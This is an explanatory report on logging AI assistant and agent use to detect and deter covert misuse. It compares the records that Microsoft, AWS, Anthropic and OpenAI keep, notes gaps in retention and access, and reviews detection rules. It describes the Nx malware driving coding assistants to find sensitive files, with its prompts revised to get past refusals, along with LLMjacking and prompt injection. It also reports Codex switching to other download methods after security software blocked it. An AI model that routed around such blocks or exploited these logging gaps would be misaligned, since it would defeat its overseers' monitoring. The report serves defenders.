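# Logging the use of AI tools to detect and deter covert misuse

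## What is AI usage logging, and what is it supposed to do against misuse?

AI usage logging means keeping a record of what people ask an AI tool, what it answers and what actions it takes. Organisations have kept similar records of computer use for decades to send out bills, trace faults and establish who did what. AI logs are also meant to counter covert misuse, in which people use a tool for purposes its owner or maker forbids and try to avoid being noticed. Government security agencies recommend logging as one defence against this. Defenders hope that someone reading the log will spot misuse, and that the log's existence will deter people from attempting it.

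### Four places to keep a record

Suppose an accountant types a question into an AI assistant on her work laptop. The program sends the question over the network with a credential, usually a secret key or login token, that identifies the account to be billed. Many employers route this traffic through a gateway, which is their own server that forwards requests. Some buy access to the AI model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, in which case the request goes through the employer's cloud account. A remote computer then runs the model and sends back an answer.

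With a chat assistant the exchange can stop there, but an agent, an AI model that acts through tools, keeps going. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries describe an agent as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. The model may reply with a tool call, which is a single request to a tool, such as opening a file. A program on the laptop or on a separate tool server carries out the call and returns the result, and the model may then make another call. One sentence typed by the user can lead to dozens of tool calls.

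Someone can make a record at four points on this route.

The AI company receives the prompt and produces the answer, so it can store both, along with the account they belong to. It is also the only party that can compare one customer's requests with another's. But it may have no record of what some business customers asked or were told, because they negotiate zero data retention, under which the company does not keep their prompts and answers. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had dropped a 30-day retention rule for enterprise customers a day after OpenAI offered such terms.

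AI usage can also be logged in the customer's cloud or office account. Cloud providers and sellers of office software give the customer's administrators a record of which login used which service and when. How much of the conversation the record includes depends on the product and its settings.

An organisation owns, or at least controls, its gateway or tool server, so its administrators can choose what to log. The logs don't cover use that bypasses the gateway, such as when an employee opens an AI tool on a private phone.

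The last place to log is the endpoint, the laptop or server on which the tool runs. Security software there can record which programs started and which files they opened. This matters most with agents, because the AI company can store the model's request to run a command and any result that comes back, but the command's other effects happen on the machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate beyond the reach of the agent's monitoring. They advise operators to run several independent monitoring systems and check the agent's own reports against system logs, which is sensible if someone may have told the agent not to report what it did.

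### Four kinds of misuser

Which of these records are useful depends on who is misusing the AI tool. Most of the known cases involve four kinds of people, one of which acts through software.

Outsiders with stolen credentials can use an AI service on somebody else's account, which security researchers call LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind these services. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case that the cloud security company Sysdig reported in May 2024. The intruders used stolen cloud logins, quietly checked which models each account could reach, and set up a relay so that other criminals could use the accounts. Sysdig estimated the worst-case cost at $46,000 a day for a single model. The account holder gets the bill, but other people can also be harmed. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer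 credentials, and its users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The account holder is well placed to notice the misuse from the bill or the cloud account's log, and so is the provider, but the log records the intruder's activity under the account holder's name.

The second kind is malware that drives an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine. On 26 August 2025, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a set of programs for building and testing software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, the code looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the developer's computer and had them search it for sensitive files. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials. They named the script after telemetry, the data that software automatically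 sends about its own operation. The security company Tenable has since found a worm that alters the settings of AI coding assistants so that the malware runs again each time the developer starts a session.

Here the developer and their employer bear the harm. The endpoint is the best place to look, because the AI company receives requests from a real customer's own account and usual machine. A related case in MITRE's catalogue also supports looking at the endpoint, although the malware there called an AI service itself instead of using an installed tool. It received commands and returned results through an OpenAI service, which gave the intruder a covert channel to the victim. Microsoft's investigators found the malware by examining the infected system, after the intruder had been inside for several months.

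In one kind of misuse, an employee with a valid login misuses a tool that the employer has provided. In a hypothetical but plausible example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company gives an agent broad permissions so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every machine and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. The employer is the victim and has to detect the misuse, since an AI company cannot know which employees are allowed to work on the firewall. If the employer kept a log of the request, it might be the best evidence left after the firewall logs were deleted.

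The last kind of misuser is a paying customer of the AI company who breaks its rules from their own account. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic was the injured party and found the pattern itself, but often the misuse harms someone with no connection to the AI company. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), release notes for a sister catalogue called ATT&CK, list an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the October additions. The victim of a break-in can log its own network, but if the attacker planned the work on a personal subscription, only the AI company could have a record of the prompts.

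### The MITRE entry on logging

The standard wording of the claim that logging helps against misuse comes from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. Its ATLAS catalogue (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) sorts attacks by "tactics", the attacker's aims, and "techniques", the ways of reaching them. It also includes case studies and a list of "mitigations", or countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, call it the definitive knowledge base of its kind. ATLAS had 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and at least 36 mitigations and more than 60 case studies by the July 2026 release.

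The mitigation that concerns logging has the number AML.M0024 and the title "AI Telemetry Logging". MITRE added it in March 2025 and last revised it on 30 June 2026. It is two short paragraphs long. An organisation that follows it would log:

- the inputs and outputs of the AI models it has deployed;
- for agents, the intermediate steps of their actions and decisions;
- the data that agents access and the tools they use;
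- installation commands;
- the identity of the agent.

The list suits agents well but covers people less fully. MITRE asks for the agent's identity but does not mention the user's, which an employer would want to know first if an employee misused a tool. The entry also does not specify who should keep the log, for how long, or who should read it.

MITRE says that monitoring the logs can help to detect threats and limit their impact. It also says that having logging switched on "can discourage adversaries who want to remain undetected" from using AI resources.

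MITRE's catalogue links the entry to 18 techniques and sub-techniques and gives a one-line reason for each. Logging can help identify whether sensitive data has leaked or whether someone has submitted unsafe prompts. It can also help audit the use of a model, expose malicious tool calls, and reveal an AI service relaying an intruder's commands. All 18 reasons concern detection or audit, and the entry cites no study, case or other reference to support the claim that logging discourages misuse.

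Several neighbouring mitigations also have no references, so an empty reference list is not damning in itself. Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique a "maturity" label that grades the evidence behind it. The lowest label, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. Mitigations have no such label, so readers can look up how well established an attack is but not how well established the defence is.

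Logging also fits oddly among the ATLAS mitigations, which CTID (2024), MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding. A log can do this only if somebody reads it in time to intervene or if it deters the attacker beforehand. The claim that logging deters attackers comes without support.

### Recording, detecting, investigating, deterring

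The idea that a log might deter misuse is much older than AI assistants. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), published by the National Computer Security Center, an American defence agency, sets out five goals for an audit log, a record kept so that someone can later establish who did what and when. The log should let administrators review patterns of access, discover repeated attempts to bypass the system's protections, and discover any use of powers greater than a user's own. It should also deter people who habitually try to bypass the protections, and give assurance that attempts are recorded and discovered, so that the log can help in assessing the damage if one succeeds.

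The four activities in that list have different requirements. Recording needs only a working log and somewhere to store it. Detection needs a person or program to distinguish misuse from other use, preferably while there is still time to act. Investigation starts with a suspicion, which may come from outside the log (from a bill or a complaint, for example), and it needs a surviving record that can be traced to a person. Deterrence depends on what a potential misuser believes, so it does not strictly need a log. A convincing notice about a log that did not exist might work just as well on someone who believed it.

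A log can therefore do one of these jobs and fail at the next. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's powers through it, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs record these actions as the routine work of a trusted agent, so the entries look legitimate and detection comes late. Investigators might still use the same entries months later to work out which contracts had changed, once somebody had told them to look. More logging of the same sort would not have helped much, because the log already contained the attacker's actions but no reason to suspect them.

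Whether the log would have deterred this attacker is a separate question, and the 1987 guide is stricter about it than MITRE's entry. The National Computer Security Center wrote that an audit can deter only if the perpetrator knows that it exists and that somebody actively uses it to detect attempts. It counted ordinary users among the "users" of the audit mechanism partly because they have to know about it. An old Oracle manual for Trusted Solaris workstations puts the condition less strictly, saying that users who know their actions are likely to be audited may be less likely to try anything malicious.

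MITRE's sentence leaves out the condition that the attacker must know about the logging. It mentions only having logging "enabled", and an attacker who has never heard of that setting cannot respond to it. Knowing about it may not be enough either. An employee who reads a monitoring notice at login can be identified from the log and could lose their job, but the buyer of a stolen key may know that the service's records will lead first to the key's owner.

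## What do the logs record, and what do they leave out?

Most business AI products keep some record of who used them and when. The conversations themselves are harder to obtain. Some products write them to a second log that is off until an administrator turns it on. Others store them in a separate system, which the staff who read the audit log may not have permission to open.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

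Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft builds into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Each use adds a record to the customer's audit log. According to Microsoft's November 2025 documentation, the record contains the user, the time, the program in which the exchange took place, the model, and the name and version of any agent involved. It gives each message an ID number and marks it as a prompt or an answer. It also shows whether Microsoft detected a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. The record doesn't contain the text of the prompt or the answer.

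The most useful field for an investigator is probably the list of files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to produce its answer. The record gives each item's name and location, what Copilot did with it (read, create or modify), and its sensitivity label if it has one, although a defect in 2025 left some files off the list. If an employee uses Copilot to look up colleagues' salaries, the record should show that Copilot read a confidential payroll spreadsheet, and when. It can't show whether the employee asked for salaries or for a phone number in the same spreadsheet.

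Microsoft does keep the text, but in the user's mailbox, where only staff with rights to run legal searches can retrieve it.

Microsoft records Copilot use automatically if the organisation's general audit log is on. It can also record the use of other companies' AI products, but it leaves this off by default, charges for each record and keeps the records for 180 days. A company could therefore have a full list of Copilot sessions but no record of an employee pasting a payroll spreadsheet into a rival chatbot.

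### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out AI models from Anthropic and other companies through a service called Bedrock. Two logs cover Bedrock, and only one records the text of prompts and responses.

The general account log, CloudTrail, is on from the day a customer opens an account. An example record in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives the user's name, the key used for the request, the internet address it came from, the software that sent it, the time to the second and the model. The record contains no prompt, and its response field is empty. When a model streams its answer, AWS adds a second record with the number of input and output tokens, or word fragments. In one example the caller sent 18,694 tokens and got 356 back. An analyst could guess from those figures that someone had given the model a long document and asked for a short reply,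 but could not tell what the document was.

The text goes into the invocation log, which AWS leaves off by default. Once a customer turns it on, it captures the full request and the full answer, along with the caller, the time and the model, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Anything over 100 kilobytes goes into separate storage. AWS fills in every field except for optional tags, which the caller supplies. If a company's internal chatbot makes all its calls under one shared identity, the log records the chatbot as the caller, and only a tag added by its developers would connect a prompt to the person who typed it. Some attackers check whether the invocation log is on before they use a stolen account.

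AWS now accepts model calls at a second web address. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, the account log leaves out model calls at that address unless the customer selects them and pays extra. The invocation log doesn't capture them. A customer who moves an application to the new address and changes nothing else loses both the text and the record that the calls took place. Even after the customer turns on account logging for these calls, alerts that filter on the old service name will miss them. By default, the account log also leaves out calls to agents that run inside Bedrock.

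### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's main channel for auditors is an interface that lets the customer's software download records. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes the interface's basic part, the Activity Feed, as a list of events such as logins, new chats and uploaded files. Each event includes the user's email address, IP address and browser. The feed never contains the text of prompts or answers, according to the *Compliance API FAQ*. Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, but customers can't recover activity from before they switched the interface on.

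Customers on the Enterprise plan can also download the text of chats. In August 2026 Anthropic extended this to Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on a developer's own machine. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* described the change as closing a gap. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says the transcripts contain the user's prompts, Claude's answers, every tool call and the text each tool returned, including the text of any file Claude read. Anthropic cuts each item off at 10,000 bytes unless the person downloading it asks for more. Images appear only as placeholders. The transcripts leave out the model's reasoning before it answers, the operator's standing instructions and the tool definitions.

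Anthropic assembles these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the laptop. If a command starts a program that deletes a folder, the transcript won't show the deletion unless it appears in the output. The system has no transcripts for developers who sign in with a secret key instead of their company login, or for those who reach Claude through Bedrock or another company's cloud.

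Claude Code can also stream events to the customer's own log server as they happen, which suits a security team better than downloading transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes this export as opt-in. By default, it includes the length of each prompt and answer but not the text, and it omits the details of tool calls. A security team would learn that the agent ran a command, and whether the user or a rule approved it, but not which command. Customers can turn on each of the omitted details separately. Every event carries the developer's email address if the developer uses a company login. If the developer uses a secret key instead, events carry only identifiers for the installation and the session, so the employer has to attach a name itself.

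OpenAI's arrangements are broadly similar. It offers ChatGPT Enterprise customers a compliance interface for exporting conversations. Its coding agent, Codex, can stream events to the customer's server, but both the streaming and the inclusion of prompt text are off by default.

Coding agents also leave files on the machine they run on. Claude Code writes a plain-text transcript of each session to disk, and Anthropic warns that anything passing through a tool ends up in it, including file contents, command output and pasted text. The local transcript can also contain the standing instructions and tool definitions that the downloadable one omits. Claude Code deletes the local transcript after 30 days by default, but the user can delete it sooner or stop the program from writing it.

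Nebulock, a security company, examined what several AI assistants store on a computer and found that some keep less than others. Claude Code saves prompts word for word and links each entry to the message it answers, so an investigator can rebuild the conversation in order. Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in AI, mostly keep cached fragments in small databases, so an investigator may recover only part of what the user asked.

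| Record | Who | When | Prompt | Answer | Tool calls | Files | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit record | User | Yes | Number only | Number only | Plugins used | Names, locations and labels | On if the organisation's auditing is on |
| Bedrock account log | Caller's identity and internet address | Yes | No | No | No | No | On, except for agents and the newer address |
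| Bedrock invocation log | Caller's identity | Yes | Full text | Full text | Within the text | If sent to the model | Off; not available at the newer address |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | User and internet address | Yes | No | No | No | Uploads, as events | Off until the customer enables it |
| Anthropic session transcripts | User | Yes | Yes | Text only | Yes, with long items cut | Text that the model read | On once the interface is on, for company logins only |
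| Claude Code live export | User or installation | Yes | Length; text optional | Length; text optional | Yes; details optional | Optional | Off |
| Claude Code files on the endpoint | Owner of the computer account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text that the tool read | On, for 30 days |

### Attempts at a common format

To combine these records, an investigator has to match a message number from Microsoft with a role name from AWS and a user number from Anthropic. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording data about how programs run, is meant to reduce that work. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of fields such as the model, the operation, the tool and the number of tokens, so that one search can cover products from several makers. Recording the text of messages is optional under these conventions because it may be sensitive.

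Claude Code's live export uses OpenTelemetry, a shared standard, but two products can follow that standard and still differ in whether they export prompts. Claude Code itself reports under one service name in the terminal and another in the desktop app, so a filter on the terminal name will miss the desktop sessions.

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a fuller record designed for agents. It has three types of entry:

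- operational entries, for each function that the agent's program runs, with its duration and result;
- cognitive entries, for prompts, answers and any reasoning that the model returns;
- contextual entries, for contact with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

Every entry begins with a unique number, the time, the type of entry, an identifier for the task, and an identifier for the step. Because all entries from one task share its identifier, an investigator could use it to trace a line of the model's reasoning to the database query that followed.

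The software does this by wrapping the functions of an agent written in Python. When the agent calls a function, the wrapper writes a "start" entry with a summary of the inputs. It then runs the original function, separates any marked reasoning from the answer, writes a "complete" entry and returns the answer. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and lets it propagate as usual.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but report no experiments, so their claim that it adds little overhead is untested. The design also has some weaknesses against covert misuse. The agent keeps working when logging fails, which is sensible for a debugging tool but lets the agent act unrecorded. The log can include the agent's reasoning only if the AI company provides it, and Anthropic removes it from even the most detailed version of Claude Code's export. The wrapper leaves the agent's own code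 unchanged, but someone has to attach it inside the Python program that runs the agent, which an employer usually can't do with a ready-made coding assistant.

### The Nx attack in four records

The Nx attack of August 2025, in which malware used developers' own AI tools, such as Claude Code, to look for sensitive files, is a good test of these logs. Okta reports that the malicious script ran as soon as a developer installed a poisoned package. The attackers went through at least four versions of the script's request for a list of sensitive files, partly to get past refusals.

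#### At the AI company

Anthropic's servers would have received the request, the file searches Claude issued and the list of files that came back. All of it would have come from the developer's own account and usual machine. The pattern across customers might have stood out, as developers with no connection to one another suddenly sent nearly the same request. Only Anthropic could have seen that pattern, but it couldn't have seen the script that started the session or what the script did with the list.

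The developer's employer could not have downloaded the transcript at the time. According to Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), that option became available on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the attack. Today, an employer with the Enterprise plan could download the transcript if the developer had used her company login, but it would list the malware's request as a prompt from her.

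#### In the cloud account

If the developer reached Claude through Bedrock, the general account log would have shown a call to her usual model, from her usual address, under her own identity. If someone had turned on the invocation log, it would have contained the request itself. If she signed in to Anthropic directly, the employer's cloud account would have had no entry for the session. The account log might have become useful later if a thief had used her stolen cloud keys from an unfamiliar address.

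#### At the gateway

A gateway that stored full requests and answers would have had nearly everything Anthropic had, and the employer could have searched those records the same day. This would have worked only if the employer had set its coding tools to use the gateway. Otherwise, its network equipment would have recorded an encrypted connection to a service the developer probably used every day.

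An employer running Claude Code's live export with the default settings would have received the length of the prompt and a series of tool calls without their details. The timing could have looked odd, especially if the developer was away from the computer.

#### On the endpoint

Security software on the laptop could have recorded which program started which. Nebulock recommends using such records to find commands that an AI tool has launched. In the Nx attack, the way the AI tool itself was launched was more revealing. A package installer started a script that started the tool, whereas people normally open a coding assistant from a terminal or an editor.

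That record would not have shown what the AI tool was asked to do. Claude Code's session file could have provided the request and the answer in plain text, if the program had written one and nobody had deleted it. By default, Claude Code keeps these files for no more than 30 days. An investigator with both records could have matched their times and worked out what had happened. With only the session file, the investigator might have mistaken the request for the developer's own, perhaps an attempt to find where she had stored her passwords.

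### Activity that nobody recorded

The simplest reason for a missing record is that logging was off. A customer who turns on Bedrock's invocation log or Anthropic's compliance interface after discovering a problem gets no records of earlier activity.

The employer's transcripts don't include what an employee does in Claude Code while signed in to a private account, even on a company laptop. The AI company may well have the conversation, but the employer has no access to it. Anthropic keeps consumers' conversations for 30 days, or for five years if the consumer allows their use in improving its models. Administrators can restrict Claude Code to company logins on the machines they manage, but not on an employee's private phone.

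A model that runs on a local machine leaves no record with any AI company. Some capable models have public weights, the files needed to run them, so anyone can download and use them without an account. Monitoring software on an employer's machine may detect a large model file or heavy use of the graphics processor, but if the misuser owns the machine, there may be no log outside their control.

Logs sometimes miss events even when logging is on. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Microsoft had stated that it recorded administrative changes to these agents by default for every customer. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that the researchers changed the settings of a test agent, waited a day and found no log entry for four types of action: changing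 who could use the agent, changing the settings for recording its conversations, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

Together these gaps could have hidden a serious leak. A person with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors, turned off its conversation log and published the result, and none of these steps would have appeared in the audit log. That person could then have questioned the agent from outside without signing in. Microsoft's ordinary Copilot records depend on a signed-in user, so they would not have included the questions either.

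Microsoft rated the problem as important and fixed it by early October. When Datadog tested again in November, two of the four types of change, those affecting access and conversation logging, were again missing from the log some or all of the time. Microsoft's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and Datadog was still seeing it in March 2026. A customer who had read the documentation and checked the settings would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Customers can find such gaps the way Datadog did, by making a harmless change and checking that it appears in the log.

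### Records that no longer exist

Retention periods vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic keeps Claude Code transcripts in its compliance interface for six years by default, or for any finite period the customer has chosen for its conversations. For customers with its arrangements for American health data, the maximum is 30 days. For business customers in general, one part of Anthropic's documentation describes 30 days as the standard period, but its *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep the content of conversations by default, except with its most capable models. A customer who may need the text should ask which rule applies to its contract.

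Thirty days is short compared with how long some intruders go unnoticed. In MITRE's case of malware controlled through an OpenAI service, the intruder went unnoticed for several months, so a session file from the first week would have been deleted well before the discovery.

Users can also delete records. When someone deletes a chat in Claude's web or desktop app, the employer can still see through the compliance interface that the chat existed and when the user deleted it, but the text is permanently lost. An employer that wants to keep the text as evidence has to copy it to its own archive before the user deletes it.

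Zero data retention deletes the most, but Anthropic may still keep the text of a Claude Code session for up to two years if it flags the session for breaking its rules. Evidence of misuse can therefore survive if an automatic check notices the misuse at the time. If a session looked innocent and only later turned out to be part of an attack, Anthropic has no saved text to review.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor the system in use. The companies that provide these systems (Article 19) and the organisations that use them (Article 26) must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. The Act doesn't list the fields a log must have for most of these systems, but for remote biometric identification,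 such as face recognition in a crowd, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing from 2 August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties will have little effect on the records that matter most for covert misuse, because an ordinary coding assistant or office chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act. Its maker and users can go on deleting logs after 30 days.

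### Records that the investigator can't open

Even when a log is intact, the person who needs it may not have access to it. The victim of a break-in usually has no contract with the AI company whose model the attacker used, so it can't download the attacker's prompts itself. It has to ask the company for help or go through the police and the courts.

Paying customers also have limited access to the logs. A business that has only a developer account with Anthropic can download the Activity Feed but no message text. In an Enterprise organisation, an ordinary administrator's key gives access only to the feed, and an owner has to create the key that gives access to conversations. Customers can also encrypt their transcripts with their own encryption key. If they disable it, the text becomes unreadable, though the list of sessions remains visible.

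The law restricts employers too. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages and then dismissed him. The court said national judges should ask whether the employer had given advance notice, whether it had monitored the content of messages or only their flow, and whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. EU data protection law also bars employers from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. An employer in Europe will therefore usually find it easier to justify a log of who used which AI tool than a searchable archive of everything they typed. It also has to tell its staff about the log, a step that the National Computer Security Center's guide made a condition of deterrence.

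In 2026 AI companies began to offer another arrangement, in which the customer holds the evidence. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covered its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that businesses objected because the rule made the models hard to use with sensitive information.

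Anthropic retreated less than that headline suggests. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, still monitors automatically for misuse, but eligible customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control and, according to The Stack, under their own retention policies. Standard customers still have to accept the 30 days. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing in August, which Willing describes as a way to check for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

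### How much to keep

The first reason to keep less data is that the records can contain passwords and private information. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in the transcripts customers download, and the session files on a developer's laptop have no encryption of their own. If a command prints a password, the password goes into the file. Malware that searches a laptop for secrets, as the Nx script did, could find some of them in the AI tool's transcripts. A log of everything employees tell an AI tool can also include medical worries, complaints about managers and half-finished ideas that nobody meant to put on file.

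Regulated businesses have a more specific objection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that many of them work under rules on who may see legally privileged material, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. Those rules do not permit a reviewer at an AI company to see it. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers on the new system, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, so their views are weak evidence of what smaller customers want.

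The main argument for keeping more is that people often learn of an intrusion weeks or months after it began, and nobody can know in advance which sessions they will need to read. By then, records without text are of limited use. For example, Bedrock's account log can show that a stolen key made 4,000 calls to a model on one night, but the key's owner can't tell from it whether the thief was writing love stories or malware, or which of the owner's documents went into the prompts.

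An organisation can ease much of this conflict by keeping the metadata, which is cheap to store and reveals less, for a year or more, and the text for a few months under tighter access rules. The six months in the AI Act would be a reasonable starting point for the text, and would suit slow intrusions better than the 30 days for which Claude Code keeps its local files. The organisation would also have to copy those files off the laptop, because they are weak evidence against a user who can delete them.

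Storage under the customer's control meets the banks' objections, and it works well when an outsider or a rogue employee misuses the customer's account, because the customer then has good reason to preserve the evidence. It works less well when the customer is the misuser. Anthropic's automated monitoring may still raise an alarm, but the conversations that triggered it would be in the suspect's own cloud storage, under the suspect's retention policy. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible organisations, which should keep out most throwaway accounts, though a well-funded front company that looks legitimate would be harder to exclude.

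## How well can misuse be picked out of ordinary use?

Even with a complete log, security teams have to find misuse among thousands of ordinary sessions, and they have five main ways to do it. They can write rules for single events, write rules for sequences of events, look for departures from normal behaviour, have an AI model review selected sessions, or plant markers in valuable files and wait for one to turn up in the wrong place. The first four tend to produce many false alarms, because misuse is rare and much honest work resembles it.

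### Fixed rules

The simplest detector checks one event at a time. Elastic, a security software company, publishes many of its detection rules, and *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is a typical example. Every five minutes, the software searches recent endpoint records for programs that opened, created or changed a file. If the program is on a list of AI tools, such as Claude, Cursor and Copilot, and the file is on a list of sensitive ones, such as saved browser passwords and cloud credentials, the security team gets a high-severity alert.

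Elastic warns that the rule can fire on security scanners that use AI and on developers whose AI tools read credential files while analysing code. The rule has an exception for Claude's desktop app on Windows, which keeps one of its own files under a name on the sensitive list. The rule can also miss misuse, because a program can list a file without opening it. In the Nx attack, the malware prompted the victims' AI tools for a list of sensitive files.

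A sequence rule fires only when two or more events happen in a set order. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* fires when an AI tool starts a program to compress or encode data and that program tries to reach an outside address within the next 30 seconds. Developers routinely do both things, but a thief packing up files to send out would do them in this order. Some honest users would too, for example when uploading training data, and Elastic rates a match as only medium severity. A stricter version would also require that the AI tool had read a sensitive file beforehand.

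Rules like these are cheap to run, and an analyst can see exactly why one fired. They catch only what their authors thought of.

### Comparison with normal behaviour

Another approach is to learn what is normal and flag whatever departs from it. Microsoft's security service Sentinel builds a baseline for each user or device from that user's or device's own history, its peers and the organisation as a whole. The baselines can cover six months of activity. Microsoft explains that a first sign-in from an uncommon location might pass unnoticed at a company with suppliers all over the world but would count as an anomaly at a tightly controlled one.

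Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* is a much simpler version for AI tools on Macs. It is a "new terms" rule, so it fires when an AI tool contacts an internet domain that doesn't appear in the recent records.

Microsoft also sells ready-made policies for insider risk that cover both employees and agents. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, its template for risky AI use can detect sensitive information in an agent's prompts and answers, as well as prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* describes the policies as running in detection mode, so they don't interrupt anyone until an administrator turns on enforcement.

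Baselines should work well against LLMjacking, especially if the stolen account has never called an AI model before. They work less well against an employee who has misused a tool from the first day, because the misuse is then part of the baseline. Coding agents are also hard to baseline because their normal behaviour varies so much.

### Coding agents that look like intruders

*Commanding attention* reports three tests that Griggs ran for the security company Red Canary to see what Claude Code looks like in endpoint records. In each, he had the agent create a file on a Linux machine. When Claude Code used its built-in file tool, the record showed its own process creating the file. When it used a tool server on the same machine, a Python program created the file, and Griggs had to trace which program had started which to connect the file to Claude Code. When the tool server was on a second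 machine, the first machine's record showed only an outgoing network connection. The new file appeared in the second machine's records, which an organisation wouldn't have if somebody else ran the server.

Griggs found nothing special about AI command-line tools in this data, so defenders can keep using familiar methods, such as tracing parent and child programs and watching sensitive files. But the same prompt can start very different chains of programs depending on which tools the agent has. A rule that works at one company may therefore miss the same behaviour at another.

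Rules written for human attackers have the opposite problem with AI agents because they fire too often. The evidence comes from Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in July. Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, examined seven days of data from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Some of its rules block an action, while others silently record it. Sophos took the rules that AI agents had triggered, grouped them by the attacker's aim that each rule is meant to detect, and measured each group by the number of different machines, not the number of alerts.

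| Type of rule | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|
| Getting at stored passwords and keys | 56.2% | Under 10% |
| Running suspicious commands | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Running little-known programs during a suspected attack | 4.1% | Not given |
| Evading security software | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Contacting a possible control server | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

One rule, which fires when a program decrypts credentials saved in a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the blocking hits on stored credentials. Its triggers included a popular add-on that lets Claude Code operate a browser. Another rule, more than five years old, was meant to catch attackers who disguise their commands with a particular kind of text formatting. Coding agents now format some commands in a similar way, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule.

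In another case OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python site. Sophos blocked the method because attackers often use it. The agent tried several variations and then switched to a different Windows program, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos notes that such switching was once a sign of a live intruder rather than a simple script.

These figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate, the share of innocent sessions that a detector flags. Sophos didn't publish the number of machines or alerts, or how many agents worked all week without triggering an alert. It also judged most cases innocent from their context. It called the browser add-on "almost certainly benign", but couldn't establish why Cursor had tried to add a script to a computer's startup folder. Sophos describes the data as a first pass and says the shift is not large yet.

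Exempting known coding agents from the rules would also exempt malware like the Nx script, which works through those same agents. Sophos favours adjusting some rules and leaving others alone, arguing that decrypting a browser's passwords is risky whoever starts it.

Elastic describes a session from July 2026 that is harder to judge. Someone on a developer's Mac was running Claude Code with fewer approval prompts than usual. A script running under the agent logged in to a web address and downloaded spending figures. The address belonged to a free tunnel service, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. The session then opened a second tunnel and installed settings to keep such tunnels running after a restart. The script retried its login until the page responded, much as malware contacts its controller, and some of its status messages were in Russian.

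The activity could have come from an intruder with persistent access to the laptop, or from a developer who wanted to check an advertising dashboard from home and left the details to the agent. Elastic couldn't tell which from the endpoint data. It advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity, reconstruct the whole session, and record both explanations if the evidence fits both. Asking the laptop's owner would probably be the quickest way to find out.

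### The arithmetic of rare events

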